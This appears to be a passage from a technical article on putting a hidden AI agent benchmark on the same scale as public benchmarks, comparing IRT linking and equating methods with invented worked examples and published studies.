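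Some public tasks may still serve as anchors. The fit in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) includes results from six older benchmarks that no longer appear in the main results, such as Cybench for security and MMLU Pro for general knowledge. These presumably connect older models to newer ones. When an old model and a new one have both been tested on the same old benchmark, its tasks are effectively common items. Neither report describes checking whether those tasks kept the same difficulty over time.

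The result also depends on how much each benchmark counts. In the May evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. A model's ability is the value at which its weighted expected successes equal its weighted actual successes. This weighting keeps a suite with hundreds of tasks from outweighing a contest with 30 problems, but it also gives more influence to a benchmark that is alone in its domain. The main results list one benchmark for abstract reasoning, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, and three for mathematics. If the fit included no older benchmarks in these two domains, ARC-AGI-2 counted three times as much as each mathematics benchmark.

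DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so more weight on mathematics would have narrowed the 460-point gap. The July report lists no abstract reasoning benchmark and does not state its weights, so ability estimates from the two reports may not be on the same scale.

One of DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores is partly a prediction. CAISI gives it 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 security challenges, but notes that it imputed this figure from a subset of them with IRT. The usual way to do this is to estimate the model's ability, use it to predict the chance of success on each challenge that the model did not attempt, and combine the predictions with the actual results. For example, a model might attempt 100 challenges and solve 30. If the predicted chance on the other 185 averages 33%, the imputed score is

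(30 + 0.33 × 185) / 285 ≈ 32%

Li and colleagues used a formula of this kind to reconstruct full scores from short tests, with an average error of about 2 to 5 percentage points, but their questions were simpler than security challenges. CAISI does not report how many challenges DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted, or whether it estimated the ability behind the imputation from security tasks alone. If it used all five domains, DeepSeek's strength in mathematics would have raised its security score. In July, CAISI fit a separate statistical model for security but repeated the 32% figure without an error margin, although the other scores on the same benchmark have standard errors of about 3 points.

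PortBench raises a further problem because it gives partial credit. Its score is the percentage of test cases that the rewritten tool passes, but the 1PL model in CAISI's appendix covers only right and wrong answers. CAISI could have treated the percentage as a chance of success, or counted a task as solved above some threshold. These approaches can give very different results. For example, one agent might pass 44% of the test cases on every task, while another passes all of them on 44% of the tasks and none on the rest. Both average 44%, but the first agent has solved no tasks if a task counts as solved only when every test case passes.

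In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future", along with a full description of PortBench. The July report's one-page appendix largely repeats the earlier one, and no fuller paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Outsiders therefore know the form of the model but not how CAISI handled partial credit, missing results or errors in the link.

### Linking whole benchmarks

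CAISI needed a result for each task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, need only one percentage per model and benchmark. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used scale from the research group Epoch AI. It treats a whole benchmark as if it were a single task with partial credit:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. A model with C = D scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from very easy to very hard. To fix the zero and unit of the scale, the team set D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, an older test in which models work out what a pronoun refers to.

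The team fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so putting the benchmarks on a common scale depends on the models that took several of them. To ensure enough overlap, the team dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

A custodian could join such a scale by publishing only the hidden scores of a few known agents. Suppose an agent with capability 2.0 scores 27% on the hidden suite and an agent with capability 2.6 scores 50%. The hidden suite then has D = 2.6 and α ≈ 1.66. A new agent that scores 60% on it would have a capability of about 2.84, which predicts a score of 78% on a public benchmark with D = 2.2 and α = 2. A curve can always be fitted perfectly to two shared agents, so the custodian would need at least a third to test whether the curve has the right shape.

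A link made from total scores cannot identify a faulty or leaked task, because averaging removes the results for single tasks. It also works badly for a very hard new suite. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models score close to zero and the curve is almost flat. Many hidden suites are new and hard, so the same bias could make a hidden score look more impressive than it is.

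The single capability number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If all the shared agents came from one developer, the hidden suite's estimated difficulty would reflect that developer's strengths.

Epoch has since changed the statistics behind its index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

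Scales of this kind also depend on which benchmarks they include. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) built one from developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, with only 10.3% of the combinations filled. When every benchmark has the same weight, several similar coding benchmarks together count for more than one unusual benchmark. To measure this effect, Lin and Lin added copies of benchmarks already in the data, which moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average movement to 0.63 places.

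Converting hidden scores to public scores depends on the distances between models, which can change even when the ranking hardly does. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a benchmark-level scale to estimate how fast AI services become cheaper at a constant level of quality. Dropping the benchmarks he had flagged for possible contamination left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the estimated price trend, a fall of 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49 log points a year.

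### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

A custodian with neither shared agents nor anchor tasks could try to estimate how hard its tasks are by examining them, without sending them to any outside company.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* tests this on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. The researchers had a language model write out its reasoning about each task without attempting it. They measured how uncertain smaller models were when predicting each word of that reasoning, and added other features such as the length of the task description. A regression predicted each task's difficulty from these features. The researchers estimate that this uses about 25 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than running ten attempts at each task.

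When the regression was fitted to other tasks from the same benchmarks, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with difficulties estimated from real attempts. The correlation was 0.225 for a benchmark none of whose tasks were used in the fitting, which is the custodian's situation. At 0.225, the predictions account for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks.

The researchers' definition of difficulty is an even bigger obstacle, because it removes the difference between the suites that a link has to estimate. They standardised difficulty within each benchmark by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of +1 means that a task is harder than most in its own suite. Suppose the public tasks have an average difficulty of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hidden tasks an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A public task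 at +1 then has a difficulty before standardising of b = 0, and a hidden task at +1 has b = 3.5. An agent's odds of success are about 33 times higher on the public task, even though the two tasks have the same standardised value.

The researchers had good reason to standardise difficulty within each benchmark. They wanted to help designers choose tasks for a suite, and differences between benchmarks can make a predictor look good even if it can't tell tasks in the same suite apart. For example, giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produces a rank correlation of 0.519 with unstandardised difficulty. But those averages came from agents' results. The custodian of a new hidden suite would also have to predict the average, and an error in that prediction would shift every task's predicted difficulty in the same direction, so adding tasks would not reduce it.

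### Tying tasks to human working time

Human working time could connect two suites that share neither tasks nor agents. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied how the difficulty of a task for AI relates to the time that a person needs for it. They used 170 tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. For each task, METR estimates how long it would take a person who knows the field but not the particular task. Liu and colleagues fitted a 2PL model to AI results on these tasks and several other benchmarks, then compared the difficulties with the human times:

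log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The straight line explained 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human working time. The team could use this line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, including those in SWE-bench Verified.

BRIDGE itself links the benchmarks through the models they share. Liu and colleagues fitted all the benchmarks together, with results for 51% of the combinations of model and task, and this put the tasks on one scale. Human time only gave that scale a unit that people understand.

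A custodian could link the two suites by how long their tasks take people. The custodian would calibrate the hidden suite alone, time people on some of its tasks, and fit a line relating difficulty to time. Someone else would do the same for the public suite. If one-hour tasks have difficulty b = 0.4 on the hidden scale and b = 1.7 on the public scale, then an ability of θ = 0.4 on the hidden scale corresponds to θ = 1.7 on the public one. Comparing tasks of another length, such as four hours, would show whether the two scales also have different units. The custodian would need to publish only the line, or a list of times and difficulties.

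This link assumes that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for agents in both suites. An hour of reading documentation and an hour of careful debugging may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. The line fits METR's tasks well on average, but a suite with an unusual mix of tasks could lie entirely above or below it.

The link also requires both suites to measure time in the same way, but existing benchmarks measure it differently. METR's times are for a person with relevant knowledge, Cybench records the time until someone first solved each challenge in a competition, and SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four broad ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. If the people who timed the hidden tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the public ones, the link would be off by about 0.85 units of difficulty, however many tasks they timed.

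## How the link is computed

Two suites calibrated separately have scales with different zeros, and sometimes with different units. A straight line converts one scale to the other:

θ_public = A × θ_hidden + B

A corrects the scale's unit and B corrects its zero point. The custodian estimates both from the anchor tasks, then converts task difficulties the same way as abilities and divides each task's discrimination by A.

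### An example with five anchors

All the numbers in this example are invented. A custodian runs its agents on a hidden suite together with five public anchor tasks and fits a Rasch model to the results. It sets the zero of the hidden scale at the average difficulty of the non-anchor hidden tasks, so that an anchor whose difficulty has drifted can't move the zero. The anchors then have these difficulties:

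| Anchor | Public scale | Hidden scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

If the two scales differ only in their zeros, every anchor's two difficulty estimates should differ by the same amount. The custodian therefore treats the variation between 0.4 and 0.6 as estimation error and uses the average difference, 0.5. Both scales come from Rasch fits, which hold every discrimination at one, so A = 1 and B = 0.5. An agent at 0.7 on the hidden scale is at 1.2 on the public scale. The non-anchor hidden tasks average zero on the hidden scale and 0.5 on the public scale, so they are slightly harder than the anchors, which average 0.2 there.

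This is the simplest case of the mean/mean method. In a 2PL, where discriminations vary, the method also estimates the unit:

A = average hidden discrimination / average public discrimination

B = average public difficulty − A × average hidden difficulty

The mean/sigma method calculates B in the same way but takes A from the spread of the difficulties:

A = standard deviation of public difficulties / standard deviation of hidden difficulties

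In the example, A is about 0.97 and B about 0.49, so the agent at 0.7 converts to 1.17 instead of 1.2. The gap between the two methods grows with distance from the anchors' average. A very strong agent, at 3.0 on the hidden scale, converts to 3.5 by the first method and 3.4 by the second.

Since both fits are Rasch fits, the 3% difference in unit is probably noise. A value such as 0.7 would be more worrying, because it would suggest that success rises more steeply with ability in one set of results than in the other. Two Rasch fits can't show this directly because each holds discrimination at one.

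### When averages mislead

*IRT Equating using mirt*, Briggs's tutorial for a statistics package, shows how mean/sigma can go wrong. He simulates two groups of 500 students, each taking a different 20-question form, with ten questions common to both forms. The second group has an average ability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the first group's scale. Because the data are simulated, he can compare each method's answer with the true values. The last column below adds what each answer implies for a student two standard deviations above the second group's average.

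| Method | Group average | Group standard deviation | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.10 |
| Mean/mean | 0.58 | 0.71 | 2.01 |
| Mean/sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Stocking–Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| Fixed parameter calibration | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.92 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.94 |

Mean/sigma gets the group's average nearly right but places the strong student 0.6 logits too low, because a few easy anchors have extreme difficulty estimates. One anchor's difficulty is −0.92 in the first group's calibration and −3.34 in the second's. About three quarters of the second group answered it correctly, and its estimated discrimination in that group was only 0.36. A curve that flat can cross 50% at an ability far from that of any student who took the test, and small changes in the data move the crossing point a long way. Such outliers inflate the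 spread of the second set of difficulties, which makes A too small.

All the methods underestimate the group's spread, which may be a quirk of this data set. Briggs warns readers not to read too much into the simulation, since ten anchors and 500 students give noisy results. The errors are largest for the strongest test-takers, which still matters for agents because people usually want to compare the strongest ones.

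Mean/mean is less sensitive to extreme difficulties, but in a 2PL it needs good estimates of discrimination, which a custodian with a dozen agents won't have. Holding A at 1 removes that need if the Rasch model fits reasonably well. A single badly estimated difficulty can still shift a simple average. If an anchor's estimated difficulty changes from 6 to 9 because almost no agent solves it, the average over five anchors moves by 0.6 logits, even though an agent at 2 has less than a 2% chance of solving the anchor at either difficulty.

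### Matching curves

The Haebara and Stocking–Lord methods avoid this problem by comparing chances of success. For any trial values of A and B, the custodian converts the anchors' hidden-scale difficulties and discriminations to the public scale. Each anchor then has two curves, one from each calibration. Each curve gives the chance of success at every ability. A computer searches for the A and B that bring the curves closest together.

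Haebara's method compares the anchors one at a time. It minimises

Σ over abilities Σ over anchors (P_public − P_converted)²

Stocking and Lord's method first adds up the curves, which gives the expected number of anchors solved at each ability, and then compares the totals:

Σ over abilities (Σ over anchors P_public − Σ over anchors P_converted)²

The troublesome question in Briggs's simulation shows why this helps. After the Stocking–Lord conversion, its two difficulty estimates are still about 0.8 logits apart. But for a student at the second group's average of 0.5, one curve gives a 74% chance of success and the other 77%. The two calibrations predict similar performance on the question, so it has little influence on the link.

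The two criteria can disagree when the anchors' errors have opposite signs. Suppose two anchors are about equally hard, but for the custodian's agents one looks half a logit too easy and the other half a logit too hard. These errors nearly cancel in the Stocking–Lord total, so the link can look excellent even though neither anchor fits, whereas Haebara's criterion counts both errors. In the five-anchor example, the errors are so small that both methods give a B of about 0.50 when A is held at 1.

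Neither method helps if most of the anchors have shifted in the same direction, because a shift shared by all the anchors looks exactly like a difference between the scales. The range of abilities also matters, because a search from −4 to 4 gives weight to regions where the custodian may have no agents and the curves are pure extrapolation.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Haebara's method that is less sensitive to outliers. It replaces the squared difference with a penalty that grows more slowly once a difference is large, so a few outlying anchors have less effect on the link. It also gives more weight to anchors with more responses. The paper applies this method to the Duolingo English Test, where each quarter's data cover tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers.

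Each quarter's calibration produces many plausible sets of question parameters, and the team solves for A and B separately for 200 of them. The spread of the 200 pairs shows how uncertain the link is, and applying each pair to its own set of parameters carries that uncertainty into the final estimates. After linking four quarters this way, the team compared the result with a single fit to all the data. The average estimates correlated at 0.998 for the questions' difficulty-related parameter and 0.991 for the logarithm of discrimination. A custodian could repeat the linking in the same way, which takes little computing for a small suite, but the close agreement comes from far more data than any agent suite has.

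### Fitting everything at once

Lee and Ban (2007) define concurrent calibration as estimating the parameters from all the data simultaneously, whereas separate calibration converts one set of estimates to the other's scale afterwards. Concurrent calibration therefore does not need A and B. In the five-anchor example, the custodian would add its own agents to the public table of results as new rows and its hidden tasks as new columns. Its agents would have results for the hidden tasks and the five anchors, and blanks for the other public tasks. The fit gives each anchor a single difficulty and chooses all the difficulties and abilities together to make the results in the table as probable as possible. The custodian can do this on its own computers because it only needs to download the public results.

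A program that describes each group by an average and a spread must allow the groups to differ. Briggs fixes the first group's average at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, and lets the program estimate both for the second group. If he had forced the two groups to have the same average, the program would have attributed part of the second group's advantage to easier questions.

The single difficulty per anchor is also a weakness. If an anchor is much easier for the custodian's agents than for the public ones, the fitted difficulty falls somewhere in between, and the list of difficulties doesn't show the conflict. With separate calibration, it would appear in the column of differences.

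A concurrent fit can also return convincing numbers when the data contain no link. *Messier* fits one Rasch model across many agent benchmarks and cautions that abilities are comparable only when agents have meaningful overlap in the benchmarks they took. It starts by assuming that every ability and difficulty comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. If two groups of agents took separate suites with no tasks or agents in common, this assumption would centre both groups near zero. The output would look like one scale, but the comparison between the groups would rest entirely on the assumption that they are about equally able.

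Every new batch of results also changes all the estimates a little. A custodian that refits the whole table each month must either revise published scores or leave old and new scores on slightly different scales. Computing resources also matter at Duolingo's size, and Jewsbury and colleagues note that fitting the accumulated data can exceed the available memory. A custodian with a few thousand attempts doesn't have this problem.

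### Holding the public scale still

Fixed parameter calibration keeps the anchors at their published difficulties. *Anchored estimation*, a help page for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, describes the steps. The program first estimates test-takers' abilities from the anchors, then uses those to estimate the difficulty of every other question. It then adjusts everything except the anchors until the estimates fit the data as well as possible. The new abilities and difficulties are already on the public scale, so the custodian doesn't have to calculate A or B.

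The custodian's scores stay on the same scale from year to year because its data cannot change the anchors' values, but any error in the published values carries over to the hidden scale. If the public difficulties were estimated from a dozen agents, their imprecision would make the custodian's results less precise too, and a standard error that treats the published values as exact would be too small.

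Winsteps can report each anchor's displacement, which is how far the new data alone would move it from its fixed value. In the example, the fourth anchor has a published difficulty of 0.8, but the custodian's results put it at about 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, a displacement of −0.1. With a standard error of 0.3, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the displacement were −1.5, which is unlikely to be due to chance, the custodian could free the anchor and have the program re-estimate its difficulty.

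Jewsbury and colleagues argue that reusing old question values requires stronger assumptions about the anchors than curve matching does. They are referring to a method closely related to fixed calibration, in which one quarter's estimates become the starting assumptions for the next. This method assumes that each question's difficulty has stayed the same, whereas curve matching assumes only that individual changes average out across the anchors. The second assumption is much easier to believe when a custodian has 30 anchors written by several people.

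A fixed set of anchors also has a limited range. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a Rasch anchor set for language models from a panel of reference models, and warns that the anchors locate a new model poorly if its ability lies outside the panel's range. In the five-anchor example, an agent at 4.0 on the public scale would solve 4.8 anchors on average and an agent at 5.0 would solve 4.9, so the anchors would barely distinguish them. The paper's remedy is to generate new items near the new model's level and place them on the existing scale. For a custodian, this would mean adding harder public tasks as anchors before the next generation of agents arrives.

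### *Growing Pains*

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of fixed parameter calibration on language models. Benchmark collections grow over time, and different models have results on different parts of them. The team wanted to add datasets without rerunning old models or changing the scale of their scores.

They used a version of the 2PL in which ability is a list of several numbers. Each question has a list of discriminations, one for each kind of ability, and an intercept d that reflects how easy it is:

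P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)))

The team fits this statistical model to the first dataset, using results from a set of reference models. It then groups questions with similar parameters and picks the most representative question from each group as an anchor. For each new dataset, the team estimates the question parameters while holding those of the earlier anchors fixed, then chooses anchors from the new dataset and fixes their parameters too. A new model answers only the accumulated anchors. The team estimates the model's abilities from these answers and uses them to predict its accuracy on all the questions in a dataset.

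Habba and colleagues tried this on two collections of datasets. The first is the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, with results for 395 models. The second is the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with each subject treated as a separate dataset and results for 428 models. They added the datasets in random orders and, at each step, predicted the test models' accuracy on the newest one. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, the predictions differed from accuracy on the full dataset by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as they added more datasets. Concurrent calibration was no more accurate.

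These predicted scores also rank the models in nearly the same order as the full scores do. The table gives the rank correlation between the two for different numbers of anchors, with a simple average over randomly chosen questions for comparison.

| Method | Leaderboard, 25 anchors | Leaderboard, 100 anchors | MMLU, 10 anchors | MMLU, 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
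| Concurrent calibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fixed parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

IRT helps most when there are few anchors. With 100 anchors, randomly chosen questions do nearly as well on the leaderboard and equally well on MMLU. The results in the last column are less impressive than they seem because some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. Abstract algebra has exactly 100, so its anchors are the whole test.

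When the team chose the questions with the highest discriminations as anchors instead of a representative set, the error rose substantially. Those questions were bunched in a narrow part of the range, so they provided little information about models elsewhere. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 reference models and the method became reliable only at about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU.

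The error of 2 to 3 points is encouraging for keeping a scale fixed, but the error of a link between a hidden suite and a public one could be much larger. Each test model had answered anchors from the same dataset whose score the team was predicting, so the result mainly shows how well a short test can stand in for a long one. When a custodian converts a hidden score to a public score, the agent has taken only a few public tasks, or perhaps none.

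The items in *Growing Pains* are also questions, not agent tasks. A model can answer 100 questions in minutes, but a single attempt at a CWE-bench task can take an hour, and that benchmark's entire public set has only 100 tasks. Few custodians have 100 reference agents.

### From ability to an expected public score

A developer who reads that an agent stands at 1.2 on the public scale will probably want to know what percentage that is. True-score equating answers this by adding up the chances of success. For the five anchors, an agent at 1.2 has these chances:

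| Public difficulty | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 83% | 75% | 60% | 38% |

The five solve probabilities sum to about 3.5, so the agent should solve 3.5 of the five anchors on average, or 70%. The mean/sigma estimate of 1.17 gives almost the same total, 3.45. Summing the probabilities over every task in the public suite gives the expected score on that suite.

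Suppose the hidden suite has four non-anchor tasks, with difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the hidden scale. The custodian finds the ability at which the expected hidden score equals the agent's hidden score, adds 0.5 to convert that ability to the public scale, and computes the expected public score at the converted ability.

| Hidden score | Ability on hidden scale | Ability on public scale | Equivalent score on the anchors |
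|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | −1.0 | −0.5 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 63% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 83% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% |

A constant shift of half a logit changes a score by about 6 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 4 near the top, so no fixed number of points could replace the conversion. The conversion also works in reverse, as symmetry requires, so a score of 70% on the anchors converts back to 63% on the hidden suite.

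The method cannot convert the score of an agent that solves every hidden task or none of them, because such an agent has no finite ability estimate. By convention, testing programmes usually convert zero to zero and a perfect score to a perfect score. For a very strong agent, 100% on the hidden suite gives only a lower limit on the equivalent public score.

True-score equating also treats the agent's actual hidden score as its long-run average. With one attempt at each anchor, an agent with an expected score of 3.5 could easily solve three or four, and sometimes two or five. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score is about 0.9. IRT observed-score equating accounts for this variation by using the model to predict the distribution of scores on each test for one common population, then matching scores with equal percentile ranks. The custodian would have to decide which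 agents make up that population, and there is no natural choice.

### Working from total scores

Older equating methods require only each test-taker's total score and anchor score, and don't estimate abilities or difficulties. They would suit a custodian that is unwilling to rely on an IRT model, but the custodian would have to estimate whole score distributions from the groups that took each test.

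For each group, the Tucker method fits a regression line that predicts total scores from anchor scores. It assumes that the other group would have the same line and the same scatter around it. This lets an examiner estimate the average and spread that a single combined population would have on both tests, and then match scores that are the same number of standard deviations above or below each test's average. The Levine method makes a similar assumption about true scores, which exclude luck.

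Kolen and Brennan show that Levine's method gives more weight to differences between the groups than Tucker's does. Suppose total scores have a standard deviation of 10 tasks, anchor scores have a standard deviation of 2 tasks, the two correlate at 0.8, and the anchors count towards the total. If one group solves one more anchor than the other on average, Tucker's method puts that group 0.8 × 10/2 = 4 tasks ahead on the whole test, while Levine's puts it 10/(0.8 × 2) = 6.25 tasks ahead. The estimates differ because random error in the anchor scores flattens Tucker's regression line, and Levine's method corrects for that.

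The correction depends heavily on the correlation. With eleven agents, the number in CWE-bench, a sample correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.95. Over that interval, Levine's adjustment would range from 1.1 to nearly 7 times Tucker's.

Chained equipercentile equating converts hidden scores to public scores without assuming that the conversion is a straight line. It first finds the anchor score with the same percentile rank as a given hidden score among the custodian's agents. It then finds the public score with the same percentile rank as that anchor score among the public agents. This requires a good estimate of every score's percentile rank. With eleven agents, each one accounts for about 9 percentile points, so the conversion jumps at every agent's score and is unreliable for the scores in between.

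Kernel equating smooths out the jumps by replacing each score with a small bell curve and adding the curves together, which gives every score a percentile rank. Smoothing adds no new information, so if the custodian's three best agents scored unusually well by chance, the smoothed distribution will still reflect that chance result.

### How the methods compare on real exams

Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods and variants on data from 1,000 Cambridge exams, each with at least 5,000 candidates. They split each exam's questions into two shorter forms with some questions in common, and used data from all the candidates to work out the correct conversion between the forms. They then drew smaller samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form and checked how close each method came to that conversion.

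Unsmoothed frequency estimation, an equipercentile method, assumes that candidates with the same anchor score would have the same distribution of total scores, whichever group they belong to. When the two groups were equally able and the forms shared 18% of their marks, the median error fell from 3.5% of the marks with 50 candidates per form to 0.5% with 2,000. When the groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, it fell only from 8.1% to 6.5%. A larger sample reduces random error, but not the error caused by the assumption, which is wrong for groups of different ability. A custodian that tests only leading agents and links them to a public table full of weaker ones has a similar problem.

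The best method depended on the number of candidates. These are the most accurate methods when the groups differed moderately and the forms shared a quarter of their marks:

| Candidates per form | Most accurate method | Average error, as a share of the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Odds-transform | 2.6% |
| 100 | Rasch model, concurrent, true-score | 2.1% |
| 500 | Model with varying discrimination, concurrent, observed-score | 1.2% |
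| 2,000 | Model with varying discrimination, concurrent, observed-score | 0.8% |

Odds-transform equating, a new method by Benton and Carroll, uses a simple curve that converts zero to zero, full marks to full marks, and one test's average to the other's, so there is very little to estimate. The Rasch models in the study allowed partial credit.

Models with varying discrimination sometimes gave very poor results with 50 or 100 candidates, probably because the fitting program failed to converge. The choice between concurrent and separate calibration mattered less. With 500 candidates and moderately different groups, the average error was 1.18% of the marks for a concurrent fit and 1.24% for separate fits joined by Stocking–Lord. Older comparisons provide little evidence about small samples. For example, Hanson and Béguin simulated at least 1,000 test-takers per form in *Obtaining a common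 scale for item response theory item parameters*.

Benton and Carroll suggest the Rasch model, ideally with concurrent estimation, as a good default. This is reasonable for custodians too, since the Rasch model needs the least data of any IRT model, but a custodian should also keep the separate fits to check whether the anchors agree. A custodian's errors would probably be larger than those in the study. The study's two forms were random parts of one exam, so with 50 candidates per form, even leaving the scores unconverted was about as accurate as many of the methods. A hidden suite written by different people could be far harder than the public one, and CAISI's fit used only 35 models, fewer than the study's candidates per form.

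## Whether both suites measure the same ability

The formula θ_public = A × θ_hidden + B converts one number into another, so it works only if a single number describes what an agent can do on both suites. Test theory calls this property unidimensionality. A set of tasks is unidimensional if, once we know an agent's θ, knowing more about its skills doesn't help predict which tasks it will solve.

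Suppose instead that two abilities matter, coding and long planning, and that the chance of success depends on a weighted sum of them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × coding + w₂ × planning − b)))

The public suite consists of short repairs, with a weight of 0.8 on coding and 0.2 on planning. The hidden suite consists of longer projects, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Every task in both suites has difficulty b = 0. Three invented agents would then get these scores:

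| Agent | Coding | Planning | Public suite | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 2 | 0 | 83% | 69% |
| Planner | 0 | 2 | 60% | 77% |
| All-rounder | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

Any agent that is equally good at coding and planning scores the same on both suites. A custodian that built its link from such agents would conclude that the scores need no conversion. It would then estimate the coder's public score at 69%, 14 points too low, and the planner's at 77%, 17 points too high. No other conversion would be correct for both agents, because it would have to give the planner, which has the higher hidden score, the lower public score.

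Measuring two abilities, such as coding and planning, doesn't interfere with linking if both suites weight them the same way, since the weighted sum can then serve as θ. It also doesn't interfere if agents that are better at coding are always correspondingly better at planning, but a new kind of agent could break that pattern.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found differences of this kind in real models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI ran models on 70 narrow security tasks and on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated attack. AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence because they cover few scenarios. AISI also can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked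 security skill or because it couldn't sustain a plan.

### Looking for a second ability

Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying variables, called factors, that explain why scores on different tests correlate. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied it to 96 model configurations that each had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of them imitate paid professional work or tool use over many steps, and most of the others test academic knowledge, scientific coding and similar skills.

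The analysis splits the variation in scores into components and gives each an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12, and the largest was 9.53, or 79% of the total. Parallel analysis, a common way to decide how many factors to keep, compares each eigenvalue with those from random data of the same size. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the random-data threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

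Other teams have also found a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found that one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance among 65 models on 163 tasks, but their parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. Zhu cites earlier studies that found as many as eight factors, and notes that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data.

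A dominant factor is weaker evidence for a link than it seems. Factor analysis finds what several tests share, so if the hidden suite enters the table as one column, a skill that only this suite requires can't appear as a factor and instead looks like noise in that column. The custodian can check for such a skill by splitting the suite into parts and seeing whether they correlate more strongly with each other than with the public suite.

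A simple version of this check uses the reliability of each suite, which the custodian can estimate from the correlation between its halves. Suppose the public suite has a reliability of 0.9, the hidden suite 0.8, and their scores correlate at 0.7. Dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities removes the effect of luck:

0.7 / √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82

If both suites measured the same ability, the result would be close to 1. But with a dozen agents, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish 0.82 from 1.

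Residuals, the differences between actual and predicted results, can show where a one-ability model goes wrong. Suppose the model predicts that an agent will solve 12 of 20 short tasks and 12 of 20 long ones, but the agent solves 17 short and 7 long. In one agent, this pattern may be due to chance, but if several agents from the same developer show it, they probably share a strength that θ leaves out. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham that found a second component of this kind in largely the same data. Burnham called it "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

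The custodian can also fit competing models and see which predicts better. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extremes. If every benchmark measured a separate, unrelated ability, a hidden score would reveal nothing about a public one. If a single general ability explained everything the benchmarks share, one link could suit every agent. A bifactor model lies between these extremes. It gives each agent a general ability that matters for every task, plus a specific ability for each group of tasks. For a custodian, one such group would be the hidden suite:

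P(success on a hidden task) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ × general + a₂ × hidden-specific + d)))

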